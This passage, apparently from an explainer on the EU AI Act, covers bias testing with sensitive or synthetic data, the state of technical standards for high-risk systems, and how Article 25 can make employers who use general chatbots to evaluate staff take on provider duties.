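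The amendment also lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias, but only in exceptional cases and only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. Paired tests on invented employees largely avoid the need for real people's sensitive data.

Official technical standards could make compliance easier to demonstrate. But as of October 2026, the European Parliament timeline listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

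The rules are harder to apply when managers paste reviews into a general chatbot, because the European Commission classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, and the chatbot's provider may not intend it for evaluating staff. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than those of an ordinary user. An employer should therefore find out before December 2027 which tools its managers use, including any it never approved.
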